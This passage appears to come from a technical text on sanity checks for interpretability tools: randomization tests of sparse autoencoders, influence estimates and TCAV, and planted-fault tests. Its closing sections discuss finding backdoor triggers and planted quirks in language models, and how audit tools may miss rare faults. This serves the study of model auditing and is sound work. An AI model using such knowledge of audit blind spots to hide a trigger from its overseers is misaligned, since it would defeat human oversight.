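Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, so a user could check the active features for any that should not be active.

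An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers use language models to describe them. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description. A judge then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the randomization check on this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They compared trained Pythia language models with versions that had random weights, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh noise in place of every word. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower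 than the trained ones.

The autoencoders may still have described the random networks correctly. A text contains only a few of the possible words, and random weights largely preserve this sparsity. If the activations are a sum of a few word patterns, $h=Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which is again a sum of a few patterns. An untrained network can therefore contain a real feature for a particular word. Yona and Greenfeld raised the same problem for saliency maps of MNIST digits.

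Training should add more abstract features, which respond to many different words. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activity across words. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. However, the control with noise inputs had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

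*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders for a trained and an untrained Pythia model with a billion parameters. The trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability, but clearly higher on most measures that use labeled concepts. One of these measures, sparse probing, picks the features most related to a concept, such as a profession, and trains a small classifier on them. Classifiers that read the model's activations directly, without an autoencoder, were right 94 percent of the time for the trained model and 84 percent for the untrained one. The baseline for such a classifier is therefore 84 percent, rather than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

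Another of these measures comes close to a planted-fault test. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on biographies in which all professors are men and all nurses are women, so gender becomes a spurious feature. They then switch off the autoencoder features most related to gender and measure how much accuracy recovers on balanced data:

$$\text{score}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

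$A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. If accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 90 percent, the score is 0.5. Autoencoders for the trained model did much better on this test than autoencoders for the random model.

The random model scored better on one measure, which tests whether classifiers for other classes still work after the features for one class are switched off. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because classifiers on a random model start from a lower accuracy. The same caution applies to the gender test, where the trained model scored better.

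### Autoencoders with random parts

A tester can also leave the language model alone and randomize parts of the autoencoder to see whether the autoencoder's training matters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first testing autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation by adding up about 20 of them. When some features were much more frequent than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

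The gap is less mysterious than it looks. The logarithms of the frequencies were spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent 8 percent of the features account for a share of about

$$1-10^{-0.08\,\cdot\,4.3}\approx 0.55$$

of all activity. An autoencoder that finds only these can already explain more than half of the variance. Someone looking for a rare fault, such as a backdoor trigger, needs the other 92 percent. Uneven frequencies are not the whole explanation, however. When all features were equally frequent, one of the three weak types explained 67 percent of the variance and recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered nearly all of them.

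Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with three baselines. The first keeps the feature directions fixed at random values. The second trains them but keeps their cosine similarity with the random starting directions at 0.8 or more. The third fixes the encoder at random values, so the inputs that activate each feature are determined by chance. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

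| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline did well on everything. Across several layers and two language models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, although the differences are often small, which is a good reason to distrust these measures.

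The baseline that did best on editing is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can have the form $0.8\,r+0.6\,f$, where $f$ is a learned direction at right angles to $r$. Its cosine with $f$ is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the directions were kept fixed, the editing score fell from 0.72 to 0.55. At a later layer of the same model, all the editing scores lay between 0.49 and 0.51, so the measure hardly distinguished the methods there.

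None of this is a weight randomization check, because every baseline still uses activations from a trained language model. A good score for a random autoencoder means that learning the right features adds little to the score, not that the tool would give the same output for an untrained model.

A later measure does separate trained models from those with random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, differing only in their random starting weights. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of them. When GPT-2 itself had random weights, the share of features that reliably reappeared fell sharply, although the descriptions of the features could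 still score highly.

Filtering features by whether they reappear is sensible, but it may well discard the feature for a rare trigger, which could be what someone debugging a model is looking for. The features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18 percent of words, compared with 0.44 percent for the reliable ones.

### Influence estimates from untrained networks

The check is easy to set up for training-data attribution. The tester ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction, once with the trained network and once with a random one, and compares the rankings. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) applied a randomization test of this kind and two plausibility tests to methods that explain a prediction by pointing to similar training examples. Some methods did not meet the requirements, and the cosine between gradients did best overall. Bacha and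 George used this measure to trace the misclassified sheep to the red squares.

Other influence estimates contain useful information even when the network is untrained. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed them on networks with random weights, using MNIST digits and photographs of cats and dogs. In one test, they flipped 10 percent of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all found the flipped labels better than chance, and TRAK did best.

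A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose an untrained network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of ½ each. For two training images whose last-layer features are $h$ and $h'$, the product of their last-layer gradients is

$$\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla\ell'=\begin{cases}+\tfrac12\,h\cdot h' & \text{if the labels agree}\\-\tfrac12\,h\cdot h' & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a picture of a cat is labeled "dog". If $h\cdot h'$ is 4 for each of ten correctly labeled cats and 1 for each of ten correctly labeled dogs, the products add up to $-20+5=-15$. With the right label, the sum would be +15. The estimate works like a vote among similar images, and even random filters capture some of the similarity between images.

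If an influence estimate ignores what the network has learned, that matters little for finding wrong labels, because the fault is in the data. It is a serious problem when a user wants to know why this particular network called a sheep a cow, because images that merely look like the sheep would seem a plausible explanation whether or not they caused the error.

A common measure of attribution quality can hide this difference. To compute the linear datamodeling score, researchers retrain a network on many random subsets of the data and correlate the actual outputs with those predicted from the influence estimates. TRAK scored slightly higher on a GPT-2 before it was fine-tuned on the text in question (0.18) than afterward (0.16). The GPT-2 had already learned from other text, so its weights were not random before fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the score describes networks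 trained in a certain way, not one specific network. It therefore cannot show whether an estimate depends on the weights a user wants to debug.

TRAK's score depended heavily on the architecture of the network used to compute it. For a ResNet-9 target, TRAK scored 0.32 when computed on a network of the same design, 0.21 on a similar network with 1.5 percent as many parameters, and 0.10 on ResNet-18, which is larger but built differently.

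Influence estimates also vary between training runs, which makes them harder to check. *f-INE* reports that shuffling the training data alone makes the scores of influence functions, TRAK and TracIn inconsistent. A tester therefore needs to compare the rankings from two trained networks as a baseline. If these correlate at only 0.3, a correlation of 0.2 between a trained and a random network is weak evidence that the estimate depends on training.

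*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how a change in the data shifts the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, since an example can change that distribution without changing its average. This suits someone who wants to repair a dataset and train again. Someone with a single faulty network still needs to know about that network, and can remove the suspicious examples, retrain several times and see whether the error disappears.

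### Random concepts and random networks

The concept test TCAV reports the share of a class's images for which moving in the concept's direction raises the class score. Even a meaningless direction can produce a share of 100 percent. If the gradient of the class score is nearly the same for all images, any direction raises the score for almost all of them or almost none.

The usual safeguard is a comparison with random concepts. The tester finds the direction for "hospital tag" several times, each time contrasting the tagged images with a different random set, and then does the same for false concepts, which are random collections of images. Suppose the share for the tag is between 0.9 and 1.0 in all ten runs, while the shares for the false concepts range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. A significance test on the two averages then supports the claim that the class score responds to the tag.

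This comparison randomizes the concept but not the network, so an untrained network could pass it. Tagged images differ from others in their pixels, so their activations can differ even in a random network, as those of the film reviews did. The direction for the tag would then be similar in every run. Since a given random network's gradient is fixed, the tag could by accident raise the class score consistently in one random network and lower it consistently in another. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison on several random networks and on several networks trained on the same data, and check that the sign of the effect varies among the random networks but stays the same among the trained ones.

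### Choosing a measure and planting a fault

Before using a measure to rank tools, a tester should confirm that it separates trained from random models. If one autoencoder scores 0.90 and another 0.87 on a trained model, but both score 0.88 on a random one, the 0.03 difference may have nothing to do with how well they capture what the model learned. This check applies only when the task depends on the model, so failing it does not rule out an influence estimate that finds wrong labels.

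Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the random baselines on the same data as the new tool and repeating the comparison with several random seeds. They also recommend examining the gap between the tool and the baselines separately for each measure, because a tool can be no better than chance at one job and useful for another.

A planted fault of the relevant kind is the stronger test, because a debugger has to compare trained models with each other. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) applies autoencoders to small language models with planted quirks. It ranks the features by how much more active they are in the altered model than in the original, keeps the top 150, and counts how many relate to the quirk. The prompts are unrelated to the quirk, as in a real search for an unknown fault. Some features may seem relevant by chance, so a model with equally long but harmless extra training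 would be a good control.

*The Model Organism Lottery* states in its subtitle that results depend strongly on how the quirk was put into the model. Minder and colleagues similarly found that the traces faded when they mixed ordinary text into the special training data. A tester should therefore plant the same fault in several ways, including ones that resemble how it would arise in practice, and count a tool as successful only if it finds the fault in most of these cases without flagging healthy models.
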